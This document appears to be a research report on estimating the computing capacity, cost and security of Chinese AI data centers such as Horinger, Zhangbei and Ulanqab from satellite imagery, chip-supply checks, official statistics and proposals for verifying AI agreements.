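The gap is probably wider in practice. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to achieve a smaller share of their theoretical performance than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature.

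Horinger is unlikely to catch up with Colossus 2 soon. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the computing capacity of 141,000 H100 chips in early 2028, but it expects Colossus 2 to have the capacity of 1,824,000 a year earlier.

### The same power with different chips

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same estimated IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei has only 40% as much computing capacity. This is because it assumes Alibaba uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 performs at about 0.15 H100e. It also uses much less power than a 910C, so Zhangbei would have about 210,000 chips, nearly twice as many as Horinger.

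If Zhangbei had Horinger's chips instead, its 169 MW would provide about 81,000 H100e. The next table shows the result for other chips, using the H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates or projects at other sites.

| Chips assumed at Zhangbei | Computing capacity from 169 MW |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, as Epoch AI assumes | 32,000 H100e |
| Huawei 950DT, as projected for Horinger's Building 6 | 46,000 H100e |
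| Huawei 910C and 910B, as at Horinger | 81,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Colossus 2 | 199,000 H100e |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, although the building and its cooling equipment are the same in every row. By comparison, Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The last row is the least likely, because Alibaba would have had to obtain a very large number of restricted chips. It is much harder to tell whether Zhangbei uses the H20 or a Chinese chip. Epoch AI says it based its Zhangbei estimate on satellite imagery, its cooling model and chip efficiency, while for Horinger it also lists company disclosures and chip availability. The United States blocked sales of the H20 for part of 2025, when Alibaba was upgrading the Zhangbei campus. If Alibaba turned to Chinese chips for the later buildings, the campus could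 have both.

H100e may also understate how useful H20 chips are. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which helps when a model is generating answers for users. Zhangbei could therefore be closer to Horinger in the number of users it can serve than in H100e.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

The uncertainty about chip types supports Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's argument, made in late 2024, that satellite imagery has limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. They doubted that images could reveal either the chips or their power consumption.

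The Federation of American Scientists answers only part of this objection. It defends two uses of imagery, checking construction and broadly estimating capacity, and neither requires knowing which chips a data center contains.

Epoch AI combines satellite images with evidence about sales and ownership. It partly agrees with Heim and Pilz, since it considers a power estimate based on a known number of chips more reliable than one based on cooling equipment, but analysts seldom know the number of chips.

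Heim and Pilz were probably too pessimistic about estimating power. Epoch AI's checks at American sites suggest that cooling equipment gives a useful estimate of a site's power capacity, although not of its electricity use on a particular day. Heim and Pilz were right to be pessimistic about identifying the type of chip, and the Zhangbei estimate shows how much the type matters. An analyst can still calculate the number of chips from the power estimate at some sites, such as Horinger, where the owner's identity leaves little doubt about the type of chip.

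Estimates of Huawei's sales give the number of chips in the world but not their location, which imagery can help determine. At Horinger, the images ruled out the North Zone and dated the other buildings, which narrowed the range of possible chips.

### Testing claims about chip numbers

Analysts can reverse the formula to test an announcement. In Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026), Envision says its Galaxy campus supports a million graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. The article appeared on August 6, the day the campus opened.

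The 120 MW of the first phase would power about 77,000 Huawei 910C chips or 150,000 Nvidia H20 chips. A million 910C chips would need nearly 1,600 MW, twice the 800 MW of IT power that Tan and colleagues report for the finished campus. A million H20 chips would need about 790 MW. Envision's figure is possible for the completed campus if the chips use as little power as the H20, but the campus could not have been running that many chips in August.

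### Export-controlled chips

Analysts can also use the formula to test plans for chips that the United States restricts. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported plans that would put roughly 80,000 of the 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips at the site in Yiwu County. These chips alone would give Yiwu about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger.

An H100 uses up to 700 W, so with Epoch AI's factor of 1.74, the Yiwu site would need about 98 MW of IT power. If a sharp image of the finished site showed cooling for only 20 MW, an analyst could conclude that most of the chips were not there. Cooling for 100 MW would show only that the site could hold them, because the cooling could be for Chinese chips instead.

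Bloomberg established that the plans existed and confirmed that construction was under way outside Yiwu, but not that anyone had the chips. According to passages quoted on skybrian-links, a collection of links and extracts, Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned Nvidia chips or could do so. It also found no evidence that smaller numbers already in the country had gone to centralized sites. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they believed there were banned chips in China but knew of no smuggling network that could supply more than 100,000 to one place. The Decoder reports that the documents did not explain how the projects would obtain the chips.

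Some coverage went beyond this evidence. Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, states that China already has the chips, although the article questions whether it can get them. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* is more careful. It reports that US officials were skeptical and that Nvidia warned that smuggled products are a poor basis for a large data center.

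Procurement records provide better evidence of chip purchases. For a New York Times investigation in August 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 public documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that were buying restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began in October 2022. Satellite images alone would have given an analyst no reason to suspect these buyers.

C4ADS (2026) found that American technology also reaches Xinjiang in forms that the AI chip controls don't cover. A 2024 contract for a vocational school specified American processors, graphics cards and facial recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and curfew compliance. The chips fell below the export-control threshold. Such a system might fit in a server room, which would have no distinctive cooling equipment visible to satellites.

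Huawei designed the 910C, but a teardown of one found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls. The 910C chips at Horinger may therefore contain restricted technology.

### Owners and users

A data center's landlord, the owner of its chips and the company that uses them can all be different. This affects the computing estimate because analysts infer the type of chip from who owns the chips.

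Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance owns and uses the chips at Ulanqab, where VNET is the landlord. ByteDance is a reasonable guess because, according to Everlyn and colleagues, it is China's largest tenant. But the same reasoning would make ByteDance a likely tenant at many large Chinese campuses, so it is weak evidence about this one.

Even if the guess is correct, it doesn't establish which chips are at Ulanqab. Patel and colleagues write that chips from Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei, are especially popular with ByteDance. If the campus had H20 chips instead of 910C chips, its estimated capacity would fall from 108,000 to about 42,000 H100e.

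Production figures are another reason for caution. Epoch AI counts all four buildings as running by December 2025, so with a three-month lag, Huawei must have sold their roughly 140,000 chips by the end of August. If Huawei shipped its 653,000 910C chips evenly through 2025, it had shipped about 435,000 by then, and this one campus would have received about a third of them. ByteDance is large enough to make this possible, but that share is much bigger than Horinger's 11%.

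The user is also uncertain at other sites. Epoch AI lists Alibaba as the owner of the chips at Zhangbei but only as their likely user. At Galaxy, Envision is building all four phases for tenants. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes them as two unnamed internet companies. Huawei probably serves many customers from Horinger.

A data center's owner may not be its only user. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site, so SpaceXAI's own models don't account for all 1,112,000 H100e.

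Documents can sometimes identify data center users when imagery cannot. C4ADS found that China Telecom Xinjiang, a subsidiary of a state-owned company under US sanctions, operates at least four data centers in the region. The subsidiary has active contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a sanctioned paramilitary organization, and also serves organizations designated as military or intelligence agencies.

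### What the sites cost

Epoch AI estimates the cost of every data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. Horinger and Zhangbei therefore have the same estimated cost, $6.4 billion, even though Epoch AI assumes that Zhangbei has different chips from Horinger and nearly twice as many.

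Epoch AI uses a single rate because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. It acknowledges that real costs vary with hardware prices, local wages and taxes.

In November 2026, Tan and colleagues reported that Envision had delivered Galaxy's first phase at a fifth of US costs. This figure probably covers construction only, because tenants usually bring their own servers to a rented data center. Envision also makes some of its own power equipment, so other Chinese companies may pay more. But if the figure is roughly typical, Epoch AI's construction estimate is much too high for China.

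Servers may also cost less there. ChinaTalk estimates that hardware for a 400 MW site would cost just over $5.6 billion with Nvidia systems and nearly $4.2 billion, about 25% less, with Huawei systems. The Huawei figure is about $21,000 per chip, including the rest of the system. Epoch AI's rate implies about $39,000 per chip at Horinger.

The table applies these figures to Horinger's 170 MW.

| Assumption | Servers and networks | Construction | Total |
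|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's single rate | $4.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Construction at a fifth of the cost | $4.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| The same, with hardware 25% cheaper | $3.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| The same, with hardware at $21,000 per chip | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Everything at a fifth of the cost | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion |

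The last row is unrealistic, since it would leave only about $8,000 per chip for the whole system. The middle rows suggest that Horinger cost between $2.8 billion and $4.8 billion. ChinaTalk's hardware estimate for an American site is also well below Epoch AI's rate, so part of the width of this range is unrelated to China.

Another error has the opposite effect. Epoch AI applies its rate to the 170 MW that remains after the reduction for empty racks, but Huawei had to pay for each entire building. Applying the rate to the three running buildings' full capacity of about 223 MW would raise the estimated construction cost from $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion.

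A single rate can also be too low. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the chairman of Foxconn, a major server manufacturer, for data centers with Nvidia's newest chips. Each data center would have up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million per rack, so the racks alone would cost up to $32 billion. Epoch AI allows $26 billion for all servers and networks.

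## National totals and what a search can miss

Adding up the Chinese campuses in Epoch AI's database would greatly understate the country's capacity, because researchers have studied only a few sites closely. National totals come instead from market research, official statistics and lists of announced projects. Everlyn and colleagues say that published estimates differ 15-fold, but they don't name the estimates. Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate includes.

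### What the totals count

SemiAnalysis tracks individual buildings, while Strider and SCSP added up the capacities in project announcements. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives a count of racks from China's National Data Administration. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure for AI computing capacity in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS), or quintillions of calculations per second.

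| Source | Total | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Over 24 GW in more than 1,000 facilities | September 2026 | AI and ordinary data centers, without planned ones |
| Global Times | 13.73 million standard racks | End of 2025 | AI and ordinary data centers |
| Xinhua | 2,185 EFLOPS | End of June 2026 | AI computing only |
| Strider and SCSP | Over 750 EFLOPS at 184 centers | Announced before March 2025 | AI centers and supercomputers, both operating and planned |
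| Epoch AI | 560 MW of IT power at Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei | Latest entries, July to December 2026 | AI buildings that Epoch AI considers to be running |

SemiAnalysis plans to add a separate figure for AI. State telecom companies, which dominated the Chinese market in the 2010s, still own a third of the 24 GW. On the same measure, SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 GW at the end of 2026.

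A standard rack in Chinese statistics is a unit of 2.5 kW, not a physical cabinet. The 13.73 million racks therefore come to about 34 GW, over 40% more than SemiAnalysis found nine months later. SemiAnalysis tracks just over 60 operators, so it may miss smaller ones that officials count.

The EFLOPS figures are harder to interpret because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations, or 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations. Xinhua doesn't state the precision behind the 2,185 EFLOPS. The total would equal 1.1 million H100 chips at 8 bits, 2.2 million at 16 bits, and 33 million at 32 bits. The 32-bit reading is implausible because *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. The 16-bit reading is the most likely because an earlier official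 figure used that format. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives that figure as 788 EFLOPS for June 2025.

Capacity figures measured at different numerical precisions can make AI computing look larger than the total that includes it. Strider and SCSP quote an official total of 246 EFLOPS for all Chinese computing in June 2024, and an industry estimate of 725 EFLOPS for AI computing alone. They could not determine the precision for many of the centers in their list, so their total of 750 EFLOPS may also combine figures measured at different precisions.

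### Announced, built, powered and AI-specific capacity

Capacity can mean what a company has announced, what it has built, what has power and working servers, or only the part that runs AI chips. SemiAnalysis's 24 GW figure covers built capacity and leaves out about 20 GW of planned capacity with delivery dates and another 30 GW of announced projects. Adding all three would give about 74 GW, roughly three times the built capacity.

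Strider and SCSP separate operating and announced capacity less cleanly. They count over 350 EFLOPS at operating centers and over 395 EFLOPS at announced ones. But they count a center as operating once any phase is open, and they list it at the largest capacity its owners have announced. The operating total therefore includes capacity in buildings that may not exist yet.

The underwater center off Hainan shows how large this effect can be. Strider and SCSP put its capacity at 2,000 petaFLOPS (2 EFLOPS). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that this is the planned capacity of 100 modules, and that the operator installed its second commercial module in February 2025.

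The same problem arises at large campuses on land. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's Ulanqab campus has 221 MW of IT power and will have 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. VNET's plans for the city come to about 1.3 GW. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from 170 MW to 351 MW by early 2028. Satellite images can show which planned buildings exist, so they are most useful for correcting totals based on announcements.

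Images are less useful for measuring how much of the built capacity has power and working servers. Xinhua reports a utilization rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide, but does not say whether this refers to racks, chips or time. The figure is much higher than the rack utilization that a Beijing industry association found in three inland clusters.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the AI share of SemiAnalysis's 24 GW, but the official computing total of 2,185 EFLOPS allows a rough estimate. If that total is 16-bit, it equals about 2.2 million H100e. At Horinger's 476 H100e per megawatt, this would need 4.6 GW of IT power, about a fifth of the 24 GW. If all the chips were H20s, as Epoch AI assumes at Zhangbei, they would need nearly 12 GW. National estimates could therefore differ 15-fold because of definitions alone, since 74 GW of built and announced capacity is 16 times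 4.6 GW of AI capacity.

TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports an official goal about 4.5 times the June 2026 figure. Reaching it would take about 21 GW of IT power if the chips were no more efficient than Horinger's.

### Why Epoch AI's list of Chinese sites is short

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch compares the capacity at the listed sites with a world total based on chip sales. Both numbers are uncertain, which helps explain the wide interval.

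Epoch AI gives no coverage figure for China, but its coverage there is probably much lower. Globaia counted three Chinese sites out of 86, but Epoch AI now has pages for at least four: Horinger, Ulanqab, Zhangbei and a Huawei campus at Wuhu. Cottier and Bye name Wuhu as the other Chinese campus likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have an estimated 221,000 H100e, about 10% of the official total if that total is 16-bit. If Wuhu is as large as Horinger, the four sites have about 14%. These shares are rough because the official figure may include chips that are not yet running.

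Epoch AI's rules account for some of the missing sites. With some exceptions, Epoch lists only data centers that opened in 2024 or later, or whose construction has started. It accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the list more balanced, so its size threshold should favor Chinese sites.

The lack of Chinese permits and company filings explains the imbalance better than the small size of Chinese facilities does. Epoch AI warns that it misses many sites below 100 MW, and SemiAnalysis's Chinese facilities average about 24 MW. But the more than 5,000 facilities that SemiAnalysis tracks in the rest of the world, with a combined capacity of about 87 GW, average only 17 MW.

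The length of the list also depends on how much time researchers have spent on it. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites on August 4, 2026, and later covered 99. Large data centers take much longer than four months to build, so most of the added sites were probably already under construction or running in August. A fifth or tenth Chinese entry would not show that construction had sped up.

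### Checking the sites against the supply of chips

Chip supply provides a separate check on these estimates. The sites in China together cannot hold more AI chips than Chinese companies have made, imported or smuggled into the country. If a set of site estimates implies a higher total, at least one of them is wrong.

Cottier and Bye applied this check to Horinger. The table adds Ulanqab, on the assumption that it also uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, and compares both campuses with the chips sold by the end of March 2026. Its power figures are based on Epoch AI's implied 1.57 kW per chip.

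| Location | Ascend 910C chips | Share of chips sold | IT power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 105,000 | 11.6% | 165 MW |
| Ulanqab | 141,000 | 15.5% | 221 MW |
| Other sites, or not yet installed | 661,000 | 72.9% | 1,038 MW |
| Total | 907,000 | 100% | 1,424 MW |

Cottier and Bye give Horinger's share as 11%, and the small difference comes from rounding. Both campuses pass the check easily. The last group would fill six more campuses the size of Horinger. Since Cottier and Bye found only two campuses likely to match Horinger, most of the remaining chips are probably in smaller sites, in places they did not search, or in storage.

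The check also limits how many such campuses could exist. Ten sites like Horinger would need 1.05 million 910C chips, more than Huawei had sold by March. An analyst who found ten similar buildings would have to conclude that some were partly empty, held other chips, or held 910Cs sold after March.

Huawei had also sold about 600,000 of the older 910B. Even if each 910B used as much power as a 910C, all 1.5 million chips would need only 2.4 GW, a tenth of SemiAnalysis's 24 GW. Most Chinese data center capacity must therefore be used for something other than Huawei's AI chips.

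The check depends on the accuracy of the sales estimate. One test of that estimate is whether Huawei could have made so many chips. A 910C contains two processor dies and a 910B contains one, so these sales required about 2.4 million dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, which would have been enough. This shows that the sales estimate is possible but doesn't confirm it.

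Chip supply also raises doubts about the official figures. They rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 at the end of the year, an increase equal to about 810,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's entire 2025 output of the 910C would equal only about 500,000 H100s. Other chips could have made up the difference, but officials may also have changed what they counted, since the June and year-end figures come from different sources. The market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, according to Tao.

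Imported chips are harder to count. If Epoch AI is right about the chip type, Zhangbei alone would have about 210,000 H20s. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing customs records with the needs of known data centers, because a surge in imports beyond those needs could point to an undeclared site. Customs records would not include smuggled chips.

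*How to Catch a GPU* uses the world's chip supply to estimate how large a hidden site could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden site, since those chips are unlikely to be in one place.

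### Facilities that are hard to see

**Small sites** are probably what searches miss most often. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW and may fail below that. This conclusion rests on a single test, in which image-classification software recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish exactly where detection starts to fail, and a larger effort might find smaller sites.

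The paper equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e. With Huawei's 910C chips, a 10 MW site would have only about 4,900 H100e. Less efficient chips make a site easier to detect because it needs more power and cooling for the same amount of computing.

**Reused buildings** lack the newly cleared land that most searches look for.

**Underground halls**, such as Tencent's tunnel site, don't appear in satellite images, although workers still have to excavate them and supply them with power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. Those methods may not distinguish a data center from any other underground building.

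Underwater data centers in China are still very small. In May 2026, a site off Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW, and it isn't completely submerged. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely way to evade an agreement than sites on or under land. Large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Builders would also need specialised ships and shipyards, which satellites can observe.

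Satellite images of China don't show **capacity rented abroad**, so even a complete survey of buildings in China would understate the computing capacity available to Chinese companies. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that big Chinese internet companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029 and approach 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW now. These figures exclude hundreds of thousands of AI chips that the companies rent from Western cloud providers. If just 200,000 of those chips were H100s, they would provide more computing capacity than Horinger and Ulanqab combined.

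### How verification researchers rate satellites

Governments would need to detect undeclared data centers to enforce many of the international AI agreements that researchers have proposed. Scher and Thiergart rate ordinary and infrared satellite images as highly feasible methods that governments could have ready in less than a year. The rating covers how soon governments could use the images, not what share of undeclared sites the images would reveal. Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they consider cooling equipment the best way to tell data centers from factories.

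Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about infrared images, which they call "particularly promising" for detecting concealed data centers because computing equipment gives off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more specific sign, a building whose temperature stays nearly constant all day because its chips never stop running. Neither paper tests infrared images on data centers. The drone flights at Vineland later showed that heat can reveal whether a known building is running, but finding an unknown one among thousands of warm factories is much harder.

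Wasil and colleagues write that a data center's total energy use could indicate roughly how much computing it does, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that a steady 10 MW load could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a hospital campus. Monitoring at this level would also require utility records, which the Chinese government would have to share or a foreign intelligence agency would have to obtain.

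The power signal also gets weaker as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same computing needs about a quarter as much power after three years, so any fixed limit in megawatts would gradually allow more computing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give satellite images a smaller role. They propose six main methods of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They list satellite images among the "less robust" supplements, partly because they also want to verify which models companies train and how companies test them.

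Scher and Thiergart also recommend concentrating on chips, though they would monitor data centers as well. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a government that watches only the largest buildings could miss a violation. Most data centers also aren't used for AI, which accounted for less than 20% of the industry's electricity use in 2024. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories made the relevant chips.

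*How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar conclusion two years later. It predicts that governments will be able to track new chips and monitor declared sites even if an agreement covers small amounts of computing, but that the search for hidden sites will fail first. It does not rule out that a state could actively hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Horinger falls within that range, although Huawei has not hidden it.

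### Old, restricted and false evidence

Even visible sites require regular images, which are expensive on a national scale. At an assumed $500 per image, one sharp image of each of SemiAnalysis's 1,000 facilities would cost $500,000, and quarterly updates would cost $2 million a year. Researchers therefore update their images of the most important sites and leave others for months. By early December 2026, the latest image of Zhangbei listed by Epoch AI was nearly a year old, dating from December 22, 2025.

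Globaia's charts connect two observations with a straight line, which can hide the gap between them. Computing capacity appears to grow steadily, but it may have arrived all at once when a building opened.

Governments can also restrict access to images. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it supplied through a government program. The New York Times opinion video *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) describes restrictions on images of the Middle East during much of 2026. Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to study conflicts, says American companies gave in to government pressure because the government is their biggest customer. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images, but Ballinger still described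 restrictions in November.

None of these cases involved China, but they show that researchers can lose access during a crisis, when they may need new images most. If the US government asked American companies such as Vantor and Planet to stop selling images, some would probably remain available from Airbus and the free Sentinel-2 service, which are European. Sentinel-2 would still show new buildings but not their cooling fans.

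**Fabricated images** are another risk. In 2021, Bo Zhao and other geographers showed that software could redraw a satellite image of Tacoma, Washington, to resemble Seattle or Beijing. A fake image of a large new building would be harder to pass off, because anyone could compare it with a Sentinel-2 image from the same week. That comparison would not expose fake cooling units on a real roof. An analyst would need the original file from the satellite company or another company's image to detect those.

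**False counts** are easier to make than accurate ones and may spread further. In May 2026, gentic.news' *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally* credited the Federation of American Scientists with finding 37 sites in 12 countries, including six in China. Gentic.news labels the article as AI-generated. The Federation's report contains no such count, and the Federation doubts that analysts could find data centers by searching images alone. Someone who saw the number elsewhere could mistake it for independent evidence that China is building very little.

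Simple arithmetic can catch some false totals. The 121,000 MW that one mapping project reported for Zhangjiakou would be five times SemiAnalysis's figure for the whole country. The gentic.news article reports a combined capacity of more than 48 GW for the 37 sites and 1.2 GW for the largest. Even if every site were that large, the total would be only 44.4 GW.

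## What imagery can and cannot show about a facility's security

Satellite images can help an analyst judge how hard it would be to physically enter a Chinese data center, but they reveal very little about how well the facility protects AI models from theft, because most of those protections are indoors or in software.

### The parts of a security configuration

A facility's security configuration is its full set of physical, personnel, network and software protections. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are among the most valuable things to steal from an AI data center. The research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

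| Part | Examples | Visible from above? |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Fences, walls, gates, guard posts, distance from roads | Yes |
| Building hardening | Thick walls, blast doors, earth banks, lack of windows | Partly, but ambiguous |
| Staff vetting and access | Background checks, door controls, escorts for visitors | No, apart from the outer gates |
| Network isolation | No link to outside networks, limits on outgoing data | No |
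| Protection of model weights | Encryption, logs of every use, a short list of authorized people | No |
| Hardware supply chain | Checks on suppliers, tests for altered or counterfeit parts | No |
| Shielding against leaked signals | Metal enclosures, filtered power lines | No |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that want to resist the most capable states, describes many of the indoor measures. It calls for sensitive equipment to be kept in sealed zones without windows or wireless devices. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. A fence around the property is only one of several possible outer layers.

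The network inside these zones has no connection to outside networks, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. At an illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second, copying out 1 terabyte would take about 93 days. A data center with such a limit would look the same from above as one without it. A visible cable trench would not show whether the network is isolated, because the draft allows encrypted links between protected sites.

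Shielding is necessary because computers give off radio waves and their power use varies, and an attacker may be able to recover information from either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such leaks outside classified settings. An analyst should therefore not assume that a commercial data center has that protection.

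Some protections are inside the chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep model weights secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, as a promising approach. Satellite images cannot show whether Huawei uses anything like it at Horinger.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

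| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Physical measures at the data center |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Those of an ordinary cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, entry only for authorized people, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and hidden devices |
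| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | More guards and electronic surveillance, a log of all access, no personal devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Many more guards, supervision of everyone inside, regular inspections of devices |

RAND's security levels include guards from SL2 up, so a guard post doesn't show whether a site can resist foreign intelligence services or only opportunistic hackers. The higher levels differ mostly in things that satellites cannot observe. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and it considered SL5 unattainable in 2024.

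Even complete knowledge of a site might not be enough to determine its security level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND also mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign. It warns that protecting weights will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so a site in China could be well protected against foreign governments and still be open to the Chinese government.

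The levels are starting to turn into standards. The US standards agency, NIST, scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft for a July workshop (NIST, 2026). By early August it had also released its own draft recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). These documents are American, and a Chinese company could reach similar protection with different measures.

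### What an analyst can see

According to the Federation of American Scientists, analysts can identify security perimeters and entrances at a typical industrial site in images sharper than 1 m. The next table shows how many pixels such features would span at plausible sizes.

| Feature | Assumed size | At 30 cm | At 50 cm | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard post | 3 m across | 10 pixels | 6 pixels | Less than 1 |
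| Gap between two fences | 5 m | 17 pixels | 10 pixels | Less than 1 |
| Earth bank | 10 m wide | 33 pixels | 20 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Mobile missile launcher | 12 m long | 40 pixels | 24 pixels | About 1 |
| Distance from the nearest road | 50 m | 167 pixels | 100 pixels | 5 pixels |

Fence wires are much thinner than a pixel, so an analyst usually finds a fence by its shadow, its posts or the strip of cleared ground beside it. A solid wall is easier to see. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a wall 2.5 m high casts a shadow 2.5 m long, which is about eight pixels in 30 cm imagery.

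Most of these features also have ordinary explanations. Builders may pile up an earth bank to reduce noise or to avoid hauling soil away. A campus may be far from the road because land in Inner Mongolia is cheap. Data halls need few windows, so a blank wall is not a sign of hardening. Air defenses near a campus would be more unusual, but they protect a whole area, so the military may have put them there for a city, an airfield or a power station.

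Fences are the most common security feature and the least informative. Ordinary data centers have them to prevent theft, vandalism and trespass, and in China many factories, schools and housing estates also have walls and a staffed gate. Commercial operators now also have to consider military attack. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March, and that Iran warned other large American technology companies they could be next.

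### How much a double fence should count

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a visible feature should change their beliefs. In an example with invented numbers, 5% of large Chinese AI data centers have protection against state attackers (roughly RAND's SL4 or higher). Of these protected sites, 80% have a double fence, as do 40% of the other sites.

Out of 1,000 sites, 50 would be protected, and 40 of those would have a double fence. Of the 950 others, 380 would have one. An analyst who sees a double fence is therefore looking at one of 420 sites, of which 40 are protected:

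P(protected | double fence) = 40 / (40 + 380) = 9.5%

A double fence nearly doubles the probability that a site is protected against states, but such protection is still very unlikely. Without a double fence, the probability falls from 5% to 1.7%, because 10 of the 580 sites without one are protected.

The result depends heavily on how common double fences are at ordinary sites:

| Ordinary sites with a double fence | Probability of protection if there is one | Probability if there is none |
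|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

Analysts could measure what share of ordinary Chinese data centers have double fences by checking a sample. Measuring the share for protected sites would be much harder, because analysts would first need to know which sites are protected.

The 80% figure may be too high. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company could put its sealed zone inside an otherwise ordinary building. In China, it might rent that building from a landlord who controls the fence. If only half of the protected sites had a double fence, seeing one would raise the probability from 5% to 6.2%, and seeing none would lower it to 4.2%.

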